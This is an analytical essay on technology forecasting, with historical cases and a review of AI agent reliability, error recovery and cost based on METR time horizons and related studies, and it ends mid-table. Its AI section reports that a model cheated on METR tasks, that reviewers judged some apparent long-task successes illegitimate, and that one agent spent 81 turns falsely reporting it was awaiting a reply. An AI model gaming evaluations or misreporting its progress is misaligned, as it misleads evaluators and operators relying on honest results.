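He was right about control but too optimistic about the wings. The brothers' glider had produced much less lift that summer than they had calculated from the published tables, so in the autumn they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing shapes. They had good wing data by the end of 1901 and a glider they could steer by October 1902. The engine and propellers followed in 1903. The propellers took longer than planned because the brothers had hoped to borrow a theory from shipbuilders but found none they could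 use. On December 17, 1903, their machine made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds. They didn't have a machine that could circle a field for half an hour until October 1905, so the date the airplane arrived depends on the performance required.

The Wright brothers' better wings and propellers made up for a weaker engine. They calculated that they needed about eight horsepower, and their mechanic built an engine that produced about twelve and weighed 15 pounds per horsepower. The engine of their rival Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, weighed about four pounds per horsepower. A forecaster who looked only at engines would have expected Langley to fly first.

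In 1896 Langley's unpiloted steam-powered models flew more than half a mile, and he took this as proof that mechanical flight was practicable. With $50,000 from the War Department he built a version about four times as large, which fell into the Potomac River on October 7, 1903, and again on December 8. The model flights, made in calm air, had not tested whether a pilot could control the machine or whether the frame would be strong enough at full size, just as time-horizon tasks don't test whether an agent is cheap.

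In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote that carrying even one man through the air at will would require the discovery of a new metal or a new force. In October 1903 he argued that large flying machines are much harder to lift than small ones, because doubling every dimension multiplies wing area by four but weight by eight. The geometry is correct, but builders don't have to enlarge every part in proportion. The Wrights flew that December without a new metal or force, using spruce, cloth, wire and an aluminium engine block. After Langley's first crash, *The New York Times* had estimated from the slow evolution of birds' wings that mathematicians and mechanics would need between one and ten million years to build a flying machine.

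Wilbur Wright's own forecast was also poor. By his later account, he told Orville in 1901, after their bad summer with the glider, that people would not fly for fifty years. He gave his Chicago lecture within weeks. The brothers used his list to decide what to work on next, but it didn't help him predict the date.

### The videophone

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, showed its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and began selling the service in Pittsburgh in July 1970. The camera and screen worked well enough. Julius Molnar of Bell Labs, the company's research arm, compared the opportunity to the invention of the telephone. Executives expected a million sets to be in use by 1980, but the service never attracted more than about 500 subscribers.

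AT&T's Picturephone cost $160 a month with half an hour of calls, which is well over $1,000 in today's money. The price was high partly because a picture used roughly as much long-distance capacity as a hundred voice calls. Subscribers also needed other subscribers to call. If one telephone in a hundred had a Picturephone and people called one another at random, only one call in 10,000 could carry a picture. AT&T understood this, so it started with businesses whose offices would call each other.

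AT&T tried again in 1992 with a $1,500 videophone for ordinary phone lines. Compression had reduced the capacity a picture needed, but the image was small and jerky, and the company gave up after about three years. In 2006, Skype added video to its free internet calls. By then, a webcam cost less than $100 and home broadband was spreading quickly. Nobody had to buy a videophone, because people could make video calls on the computers they already owned and, from 2010, on the iPhone.

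The last missing advance was cheap capacity in ordinary homes. AT&T knew that capacity was expensive, but expected to supply it as a special telephone service. A forecaster in 1970 could hardly have listed the internet among the advances needed, since the first two computers on its ancestor, the Arpanet, had exchanged their first message only eight months before the Pittsburgh launch.

Michael Noll, who had worked at Bell Labs, later concluded that most people didn't need to see the person they were calling. The popularity of free video calls has weakened that explanation. Zoom counted 300 million meeting participants a day in April 2020, though a pandemic was keeping people at home and many people still prefer to talk without a picture. It seems that many people wanted video calls if they were free, and very few wanted them at $160 a month. Demand and price were therefore a single requirement,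 as are an AI agent's reliability and its cost.

### The handheld computer

Apple began selling the Newton, a pocket computer with a pen, in August 1993 for about $700. John Sculley, who was Apple's chief executive while the company developed the Newton, expected computers, communications and media to merge into a market worth more than $3 trillion within about a decade. Andrew Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel, called the idea of a wireless communicator in every pocket "a pipe dream driven by greed".

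The designers of Apple's Newton thought that a computer without a keyboard had to read handwriting, but their first version read it so badly that it was widely mocked. Apple improved the recognition but dropped the product in 1998. The Palm Pilot, launched in 1996 at $299, sold more than a million units by having its owners learn a simplified alphabet. The iPhone later did without a pen. A forecaster in 1993 who waited for good handwriting recognition would have been tracking an advance that handheld computers turned out not to need.

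General Magic, a company that came out of Apple in 1990, wanted to make a pocket device for messages, shopping and travel bookings. Sony sold the first one in 1994 for about $800, but it connected through a telephone socket to a private AT&T network that offered little to do. Only a few thousand people bought one. AT&T closed the network in 1996, by which time the World Wide Web, which did not exist when General Magic was founded, had made it pointless.

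Apple released the iPhone in June 2007. It had 128 megabytes of working memory, about 200 times as much as the first Newton had in 1993, or a doubling every 22 months. Someone in 1993 could have extended that trend fairly accurately, but could not have known how many doublings a good pocket computer would need. The iPhone also needed a cheap screen that could sense several fingers at once, and a telephone company willing to let Apple control the software.

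In April 2007 Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, said the iPhone had "no chance" of gaining significant market share, partly because it cost $500. The price was a real obstacle, but he treated it as permanent. Apple cut it by $200 in September, and the next year's model cost $199 with a contract. Apple passed Steve Jobs's target of selling ten million phones in 2008, or 1% of the market.

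### Driverless cars

A driverless taxi needs affordable sensors, a detailed map of the city, permission to operate, and software that can handle whatever happens on the road. Sensors became cheaper early. Fortune (2016) reported that the price of a lidar unit, which measures distances with laser light, had fallen from about $70,000 to under $8,000 in a few years.

Some states also gave permission early. *The winding road to fully automated cars passes more milestones* (2017) describes a 2015 order by Arizona's governor that kept the state "hands off". By late 2017 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was running cars near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. California began allowing driverless tests in April 2018, according to Slashdot's *California may soon allow passengers in driverless cars*. The cars did not need the kind of federal approval that a new aircraft does. Waymo has to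 map each city, but Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* (2026) reports that it can sometimes go from mapping to paid rides within months. It takes much longer where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis.

The driving itself took longest. Slashdot's *Fully Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Due Out This Year, Alarming Critics* reported in October 2018 that Waymo was expected to open a driverless service to the public in Phoenix within three months. Waymo opened a service that December, but with safety drivers, and did not offer the general public rides without them until October 2020.

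Other companies' forecasts missed by more, and some independent forecasters came closer. *Self-driving car bets* (2023) recounts its writer's dozen or so even-odds bets, made in early 2016, that self-driving ride services would reach ten American cities by July 2023. He lost, but Waymo reached its tenth market in February 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, so it took ten years rather than the seven and a half he estimated. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought driverless taxis would take longer than most people expected, and objected to calling Waymo's Phoenix trial a taxi service when only 400 pre-approved people could use it.

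| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can use the cars within five years | Public driverless rides from 2020, in one area |
| Even-odds bets, early 2016 | Ten US cities by July 2023 | Ten markets in February 2026 |
| Ford, August 2016 | Large numbers of driverless cars for ride services in 2021 | The company it relied on closed in 2022 |
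| Rodney Brooks, January 2018 | Ten major US cities no earlier than 2025 | Ten markets in February 2026 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | About 1,300 in December 2026 |

Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* is the source of the number for Tesla's fleet. Companies raising money or selling cars had a reason to name early dates, so the dates they missed show little about forecasting methods.

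### Rare situations

Self-driving cars were delayed mainly by the long tail of situations that are each rare but together come up all the time, such as a mattress on the road or a police officer waving cars through a red light. A demonstration tests few of these. A car that makes a serious mistake once every 100 miles will complete a ten-mile demonstration without one about 90% of the time, and its passengers will conclude that the technology is nearly ready.

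Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026, and that its average trip that quarter was 4.25 miles. That makes about 217,000 miles a day with passengers. The demonstration car would make about 2,170 serious mistakes over that distance, and reducing this to one a day would take about 11 halvings of the error rate. If the rate halved once a year, a car good enough to impress a journalist in 2014 would be ready for service in 2025.

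A forecaster could have followed this as a trend, because California made companies report how often a test driver had to take over. Google's cars went 1,244 miles between takeovers in the first report, for 2015, and 5,128 miles in 2016. If that distance had kept quadrupling each year, it would have reached about 328,000 miles by 2019. The actual figure for 2019 was about 13,200, or 25 times less. A trend with only two points is very unreliable, and the companies had some freedom to decide which takeovers counted. There was also no agreed threshold for removing safety drivers, and Waymo removed its own at a level of reliability, by this measure, that many people would have thought far too low.

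Even a safe car takes time to prove safe. Human drivers in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles when Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse:

miles needed = ln(20) ÷ death rate per mile = 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

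By August 2026 Waymo had driven over 200 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes that Waymo's first 10 million miles took ten years and the next 10 million took about one. A company with a large fleet can accumulate miles quickly, but it can't build a large fleet until regulators and passengers trust the cars.

Some sceptics made the opposite mistake about the long tail. *I was wrong about self-driving* retracts an earlier assumption that the technology would stop improving before it was good enough for all conditions, and that broad deployment would always be five years away. Its writer changed his mind when he saw Waymo testing in New York. He had been right about the obstacle, but had no estimate of how fast engineers were reducing it.

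### The bet between Lee and Avent

In 2010 the journalists Ryan Avent and Timothy Lee bet $500 on whether Avent's newborn daughter would ever need to learn to drive. The Dish's *Learning To Drive, RIP* (2010) printed the terms. Lee would win if, on her sixteenth birthday in 2026, a person without a licence could not legally get into a self-driving car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia, fall asleep, and wake up there three or four hours later. The car had to be generally available and drive without anyone guiding it from inside or remotely.

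In a passage that National Review quoted, Lee argued that juries would award much larger sums against a car manufacturer than against an ordinary driver, so self-driving cars would have to be far safer than human drivers before companies accepted the risk. He also thought regulators would be more afraid of approving a car that killed someone than of delaying one that would have saved lives. In effect, he expected approval to be the last requirement met, and he thought regulators' caution would delay it past 2026 even if everything else went in Avent's favor.

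Years later Lee had doubts about that. R Street Institute's *Regulators are eager for driverless cars—and I might lose a bet* quotes Caleb Watney, an analyst at the institute, who had also expected much more pushback than there was. Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that he won the bet when it came due in March 2026. In the notes to their podcast, *AI Summer*, Lee and Dean Ball concede that Lee was right for the wrong reasons, because rare situations and logistics had slowed Waymo more than regulation had.

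That is fair for the country as a whole, but the bet was about one route, which crosses four jurisdictions, mostly on freeways. When Waymo announced in 2025 that it would come to Washington, the city had no law allowing driverless taxis. Lee had also written that he doubted consumers would get self-driving cars before the 2030s, but by March 2026 people in ten American markets could hail one. He won the bet partly because its terms combined several requirements that a local taxi service can avoid.

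Another bet depends even more on its threshold. In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Jeff Atwood, writing as codinghorror, bet his fellow programmer John Carmack $10,000 that cars able to drive themselves in all conditions would not be on sale to passengers in major cities by January 1, 2030. Waymo's cars keep to areas and conditions the company has prepared for, so Atwood could win even if driverless taxis with such limits were common.

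### Driverless service in late 2026

In its *2025 year in review* (2025), Waymo expected to be giving a million rides a week by the end of 2026. It was giving more than 400,000 in February 2026 and 500,000 in March, twice as many as eleven months earlier. At that pace it would have reached a million in about February 2027, so its forecast depended on faster growth. In November, however, its public figure was still "over half a million". FutureSearch (2026) estimates the true figure at between 550,000 and 700,000, counts 4,488 vehicles in 15 cities, and considers a million by the end of the year highly improbable.

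On November 11 California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company then stopped freeway rides everywhere, which in California was the second stop that year. Permission eventually became an obstacle because of rare situations that Waymo's cars still handled badly. A forecaster who had marked permission as "arrived" in 2018 and treated it as independent of driving ability would have missed this.

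Cost isn't settled either. Hubbard found that nearly 48% of Waymo's miles in California from July to September carried no passenger, up from 41% in the previous quarter, and that cars needed remote help about four times per 100 rides. The collision rate fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in seven quarters. Remote helpers are a bypass, like the spending limit that stops a runaway bookkeeping agent and calls in a human. They let the service open years before the software could handle everything alone, but they still cost money.

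Baidu runs a similarly ambitious service in China. Its robotaxis had reached 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million kilometres (about 21 million miles) in the third quarter, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's results. By comparison, Waymo drove 33 million miles in California alone.

### Long lists of old forecasts

Four famous technologies are a poor sample. People retell the story of the Picturephone because its makers were so wrong, and they rarely write about forecasts that came true on schedule. The sample also leaves out technologies that never arrived. A better test is to score every item on a complete list of old forecasts.

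The best-known list of technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000* (1967), in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel of technologists and futurists rate the forecasts, and they judged fewer than half good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, but fewer than half were right in every other field. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, considered Albright's method reasonable and used his scores in its own evaluation of the book.

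Albright's (2002) explanation was that computing rested on a sustained trend. Cheaper and more capable chips made more complex products possible, and falling costs allowed more people to experiment. He therefore advised forecasters to look for lasting trends in the underlying technologies. This advice to extend component trends suits both forecasters who follow the price of computing power and those who follow the whole capability.

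Extending trends would have worked badly in most other fields. The economist John Kay pointed out that anyone in 1966 who projected the past pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened. For example, there are still no artificial moons lighting cities or people living in undersea colonies. Electronics was the one large area where the same method would have led people to expect too little progress. A trend is only useful for forecasting while whatever drives it continues, and the trend in transport had looked reliable in 1966.

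Military forecasts did better. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored predictions from the 1990s about weapons and equipment that would exist by 2020. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) put the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on what counts as accurate. Accuracy differed significantly between forecasts about gathering and processing information and other forecasts. Kott explained in *War on the Rocks* that such long horizons matter to armies because a major weapon takes about two decades to go from concept to first use, often after ten years or more of basic science.

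That slowness may also be why the forecasts were good. If a weapon takes twenty years to develop, somebody who knows the research programmes in 1995 can see much of what will exist in 2020. The 76% also means little without a comparison. Forecasting that armies would use more drones is much easier than forecasting a particular kind of laser weapon, but each correct forecast adds the same amount to the percentage.

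This problem is central to Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* Most old forecasts were too vague to score with confidence, and almost none came with probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. It is also hard to tell how serious the forecasters were or how difficult the questions looked at the time. Muehlhauser concluded that we can learn rather little from the record about how well people can forecast ten years or more ahead. The scores from Albright's panel deserve the same caution, since Kahn and Wiener called their innovations "very likely" without saying whether that meant 60% or 95%.

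New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) summarizes a larger study that did compare methods. Of nine forecast attributes, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they covered shorter horizons. This is some support for extending a measured trend over asking an expert for a date. But people use quantitative methods where they have data, and fields with long series of data may be easier to predict.

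### Which method the record favours

None of the forecasters in the four cases estimated a probability for each enabler and multiplied them together, so the cases can't show whether that calculation works. They do show how well people identified the enablers. Wilbur Wright named the requirement that had held others back, and he had the advantage of flying his own gliders. AT&T knew that capacity was expensive but not where cheap capacity would come from. The Newton's designers worked hardest on something their successors left out. Lee put permission last, but rare situations were the larger obstacle. A list of enablers seems to be much more useful when it comes from people who have built and tested the technology, though even a good list can miss a substitute that doesn't exist yet.

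Holistic judgment had the same range of results. Langley extrapolated too far from the success of his models, and Molnar's comparison with the telephone was misleading. The person who bet on ten cities was about a third too optimistic, which is a good result over ten years, though people also happen to know about his losing bets. Doubters who gave no date, or who treated a current gap as permanent, did badly in all four cases.

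Where a steady trend existed, as in computing, extending it worked better than any other method in the record. It worked for single components, such as memory, but rarely gave a date for a finished product, because nobody knew what threshold the components had to reach. The record therefore supports measured trends over unaided opinion, but offers little evidence on whether to measure the parts or the whole. The good scores for computer and communications forecasts are some encouragement to a forecaster considering the bookkeeping agent. But the agent will also meet rare situations, such as a supplier that changes its name and bank account in the same week. A trial of a few hundred invoices would reveal little about how it handles them, just as a ten-mile drive reveals little about rare situations on the road.

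## Whether AI agents' memory, tool use, error recovery and cost have improved together

An agent doesn't need to meet a rare situation to fail at long work, because ordinary small errors add up too. Suppose it gets each step right 99% of the time and any error ruins the job. It will then finish a job of 100 steps only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it notices and repairs 80% of its errors, only 0.2% of steps do lasting damage, and it finishes 82% of the time. The general formula is

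P(success) = (1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ

where e is the chance of an error at each step, r is the share of errors the agent repairs, and n is the number of steps.

Error recovery can substitute for accuracy, because repairing 80% of errors has the same effect as making a fifth as many. Longer jobs need better recovery or higher accuracy. Over 1,000 steps, the same agent's chance of finishing falls from 82% to 14%. To get back to 82%, it must either make a tenth as many errors or repair 98% of them instead of 80%.

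The formula assumes that errors are independent and that every repair comes in time. An agent can correct a wrong account number before it pays a supplier, but if it notices the mistake a week after paying, the money may be lost.

### Ord's half-life

Nobody publishes e and r for each new model, but the way success falls with task length gives some information about them. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used METR's results in this way in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. Success then declines like radioactivity, and the agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life:

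P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^(t ÷ 50% horizon)

In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The model also predicts the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of it.

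Ord thought the good fit suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks, each of which the agent has to get right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. But a constant failure rate alone doesn't imply poor recovery, because an agent that repairs a steady 80% of its errors would also fail at a constant, though lower, rate.

METR publishes both 50% and 80% horizons for many models, so Ord's prediction is easy to check. The first pair of figures below comes from Ord, and the next two from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The rest come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October 2026.

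| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% as a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 min | 15 min | 25% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 22% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 h | 49 min | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 h | 66 min | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 h | 70 min | 10% |
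| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 h | 90 min | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 h | 54 min | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 h | 3.1 h | 18% |

All nine models have shares below the 32% that Ord predicted. This pattern is more reliable than any single row. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours at 50% and from 27 to 170 minutes at 80%.

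The table stops in April 2026 because METR has not published a trustworthy pair for any newer model. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and METR estimated its 50% horizon at 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

### Why the 80% horizon is so short

One reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which is why GPT-5 always succeeded on some two-hour tasks and always failed on others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, or 22% as long, even though its failure rate is constant within every task. This happens because the hard tasks lower its overall success rate even at short lengths, while the easy tasks slow the decline at longer ones.

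Ord had pointed out this possibility himself, and in February 2026 he gave up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credited an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution. This adds a number, k, that describes how the failure rate changes during a task:

P(success on a task of length t) = exp(−(t ÷ λ)ᵏ)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant and λ sets its level. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. With a k of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon, close to the ratio in most of the recent pairs in the table.

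The estimate for people was about 0.37. By the same formula, a person's 80% horizon would be about 5% of their 50% horizon. A wide gap between the two horizons therefore doesn't indicate poor error recovery. It could mean that someone who gets through the early part of a task rarely fails afterwards. It could also come from averaging people of different ability, just as averaging easy and hard tasks produces a gap for agents.

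Cheating probably widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Metavert reports METR's finding that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate. Counting those runs as successes raises an agent's score mainly on long tasks, so it lengthens the 50% horizon more than the 80% one.

The 80% figures for 2025 are also less certain than they look. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as their length rises from two minutes to 30. The 80% horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5 all fall in that range, so a small change in any of these models' scores could have moved its horizon by many minutes.

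Forecasters can use the 50% horizon to estimate when the 80% horizon will reach the same length, because the two have grown at similar rates. In March 2025, METR's doubling times were 212 days at 50% success and 213 days at 80%. If the 80% horizon stays at about a sixth of the 50% horizon, it reaches any given length 2.6 doublings later, which is a little over nine months at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling. In early 2025, when the ratio was a quarter and the doubling time was seven months, the delay was 14 months. Agents therefore now reach 80% success on tasks of a given length sooner after reaching 50%, although the ratio hasn't improved.

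A company would want its bookkeeping agent to succeed much more often than 80% of the time, but the evidence doesn't establish how long a task agents can complete that reliably. Ord notes that METR's curve and the Weibull curve fit the data about equally well, yet METR's gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

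### Carrying out a plan

Time horizons measure planning, knowledge and execution together. In 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues isolated execution by giving language models the plan and all the information they needed. On each turn, a model looked up the numbers listed beside some words and added them to a running total.

Larger models kept the running total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were perfect on a single turn. But accuracy per turn fell as the run went on, and fell further when researchers filled the history with wrong answers, which shows that earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. Training models to reason step by step fixed this, but making them larger didn't. GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432.

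The effect of past mistakes seems to contradict Hamilton's result that failure rates fall during a task. Both can be true because METR's collection mixes easy and hard tasks, and the agents that get far into a task are mostly working on easy ones. The experiment is better evidence of what happens within a single run. It also links memory to error recovery, since an agent that keeps an accurate record of its mistakes may imitate them.

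### The same task five times

A company also needs to know whether an agent that handled an invoice correctly today will do so tomorrow. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds.

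Reliability improved only slightly over those two years, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none in research. Models that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

This looks hard to square with METR's data, in which the 80% horizon grew about twelvefold in 14 months. Much of the difference comes from how Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency. If p is the share of the five runs that succeed, a task's score is

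(2p − 1)²

A task's consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now completes it four times out of five has become much more useful, but its consistency score has dropped from 1 to 0.36. The measure is meant to be independent of ability, so flat scores don't mean that agents fail as often as they used to.

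Consistency still matters to a company. Suppose a company receives ten equally common kinds of invoice. One agent handles nine kinds perfectly and always fails on the tenth, while another handles every kind correctly 90% of the time. Both are right 90% of the time overall. The company can send the tenth kind to a clerk and let the first agent handle the rest unchecked, but it has to check everything the second agent does.

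People could do less of that checking if an agent could identify the tasks it had probably failed. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after every task how confident it was that it had succeeded. Recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate much better than earlier models' did. Their ability to tell individual successes from failures improved on customer service tasks but not on research tasks, where some of the newest models were worse.

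### Forgetting and bad plans

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) use a benchmark called HORIZON to study what goes wrong as tasks get longer. They lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks. GPT-5 mini and Claude 4 Sonnet did fairly well on the shorter tasks, but their success rates dropped sharply as the tasks grew. The drop came after very few extensions on web tasks and much later on database and operating system tasks.

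The researchers had a language model assign causes to the failures in over 3,100 runs. On 40 failed runs, its labels agreed closely with one expert's, more closely than two experts' labels agreed with each other. They concluded that planning errors and forgetting become the main causes of failure as tasks get longer.

The failure totals support the conclusion about planning better than the one about forgetting. Poor planning, misread instructions, unnoticed changes in the environment and accumulated errors made up 72.5% of the failures. Lost information, ignored constraints and false assumptions made up the other 27.5%, so memory problems caused at most that share.

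HORIZON distinguishes two memory failures that need different remedies: an agent can lose information when its history outgrows the context window, or ignore information that is still there. For example, one shopping agent set a filter for new products but, after a long search, put a refurbished one in the cart. A larger context window would help with lost information but might make ignored instructions more common, since each instruction would be surrounded by more text.

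Wang, Bai and colleagues also argue that bigger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems. Results from two 2025 models aren't enough to establish that, and recall within one long text has improved quickly since. In a test Anthropic uses, a model must find a particular one of eight similar passages hidden in about a million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% in February 2026. The test doesn't cover memory across months, for which there is still no comparable series of results.

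### Mistakes that nobody tells the agent about

Agents recover well from obvious failures. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random 20% of the time, with timeouts, login errors and garbled responses. Most models did nearly as well as without the faults, because they tried again or found another way. Renaming and rearranging the tools' data also did little harm. But rewording the instructions without changing their meaning lowered many models' scores.

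Agents find it much harder to correct their own wrong beliefs. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically came about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the agents saw something before the end that contradicted the mistaken belief, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

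In one reported case, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, though it could have checked the recipient on any of them.

The study can't supply a value for r. It includes only failed runs, so it leaves out any error that an agent repaired in time, which explains why none of the responses worked. A language model did the labelling, and the runs come from older systems. The study does show that agents often have the evidence they need to notice a mistake, so using that evidence better could prevent many failures.

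A harness can supply some of the error recovery that a model lacks. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saved the agent's files and conversation at every step, so an agent that got stuck could return to an earlier point with a note about what hadn't worked. On 82 engineering assignments, each with a hidden list of requirements, GPT-5.4 completed 62% without being able to go back.

Rewinding to an earlier point worked better than carrying on or starting from scratch, for both GPT-5.4 and its smaller version. GPT-5.4 performed much worse when another model vetoed unsafe actions. Agents that could only carry on stopped improving earliest, which suggests that a cluttered history and damaged files were part of the reason.

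The assignments did not test the hardest part of recovery, noticing that something is wrong, because the agent was told after each submission which requirement it had failed first. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that agents usually miss their own errors. They estimated that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough to recover in only 35 of their 95 runs, since a faulty plan would usually lead to the same mistake again.

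Rewinding also can't undo anything outside the agent's files, such as an invoice payment the bookkeeping agent has already made. Worse, Wang, Wen and colleagues cite research in which restored agents repeated actions they had already completed, including payments.

### Tool use

Tool use has improved most clearly. When researchers introduced τ-bench in 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the benchmark's customer-service tasks and had less than a 25% chance of completing a retail task eight times in a row. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 98.7% on the telephone-company tasks in the benchmark's successor. On OSWorld, which tests whether an agent can operate ordinary desktop software, the best model completed about 12% of tasks in April 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 66% of a corrected version in November 2025, compared with about 72% for people.

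Errors in the benchmark caused some of the older failures. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, such as wrong answer keys. All the models scored better without those tasks. The true improvement is therefore smaller than the rise in scores, but still large.

An agent can format a command correctly and still put the wrong number in it. In Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service tests, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones. But every model's most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which would be one of the most serious weaknesses in a bookkeeping agent.

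### The cost of a completed task

The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen sharply. In March 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50. Lifland and Jurkovic used that median in their gap model.

Companies that want long tasks done, though, buy the best model available rather than a fixed level of ability, and the best model's price has fallen slowly. OpenAI charged $60 for a million output tokens from GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic charged $25 for a million from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Agents also produce far more text per task than chatbots did. Ord found some evidence that the cost per hour of human work replaced has been rising for tasks at the limit of what each new agent can do.

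Even so, the computing bill is usually small compared with wages. METR reported in 2025 that more than 80% of its agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged. That comparison leaves out failed runs, and a company has to pay for those too:

cost per completed task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive per completed assignment. Zhuang and colleagues tested models on assignments and counted every model response and tool call as an event. GPT-5.4 used 51 events per assignment and completed 62% of them, or 81 events per completed assignment. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 used 312 and completed 28%, or about 1,100 per completed assignment. Kimi's price per event would have to be about one-fourteenth of GPT-5.4's for a completed assignment to cost the same. This comparison is rough because events vary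 in length.

Having a person check an agent's work usually costs more than the computing. Suppose an attempt costs $2 in computing, a person paid $60 an hour needs ten minutes to check it, and the agent succeeds half the time. Each completed task then costs ($2 + $10) ÷ 0.5 = $24. Halving the price of computing reduces this to $22, while raising the success rate to 90% reduces it to about $13. The saving could be larger if the agent could reliably identify which results needed checking. For work like this, whether an agent meets a cost threshold depends more on its reliability than on the price of computing.

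The cost of running an agent is also hard to predict. Rabanser and colleagues found that the amount of computing an agent used varied widely between runs of the same research task, and varied more when the task was harder. Gemini models and many Claude models took many more actions on harder tasks, whether or not that helped.

### Which enabler lags

Apart from the two time horizons, these measures cover different tasks and dates, so the table can show which have changed a lot and which hardly at all, but not exactly how their speeds compare.

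| What was measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 59 minutes, February 2025 | 17.4 hours, April 2026 |
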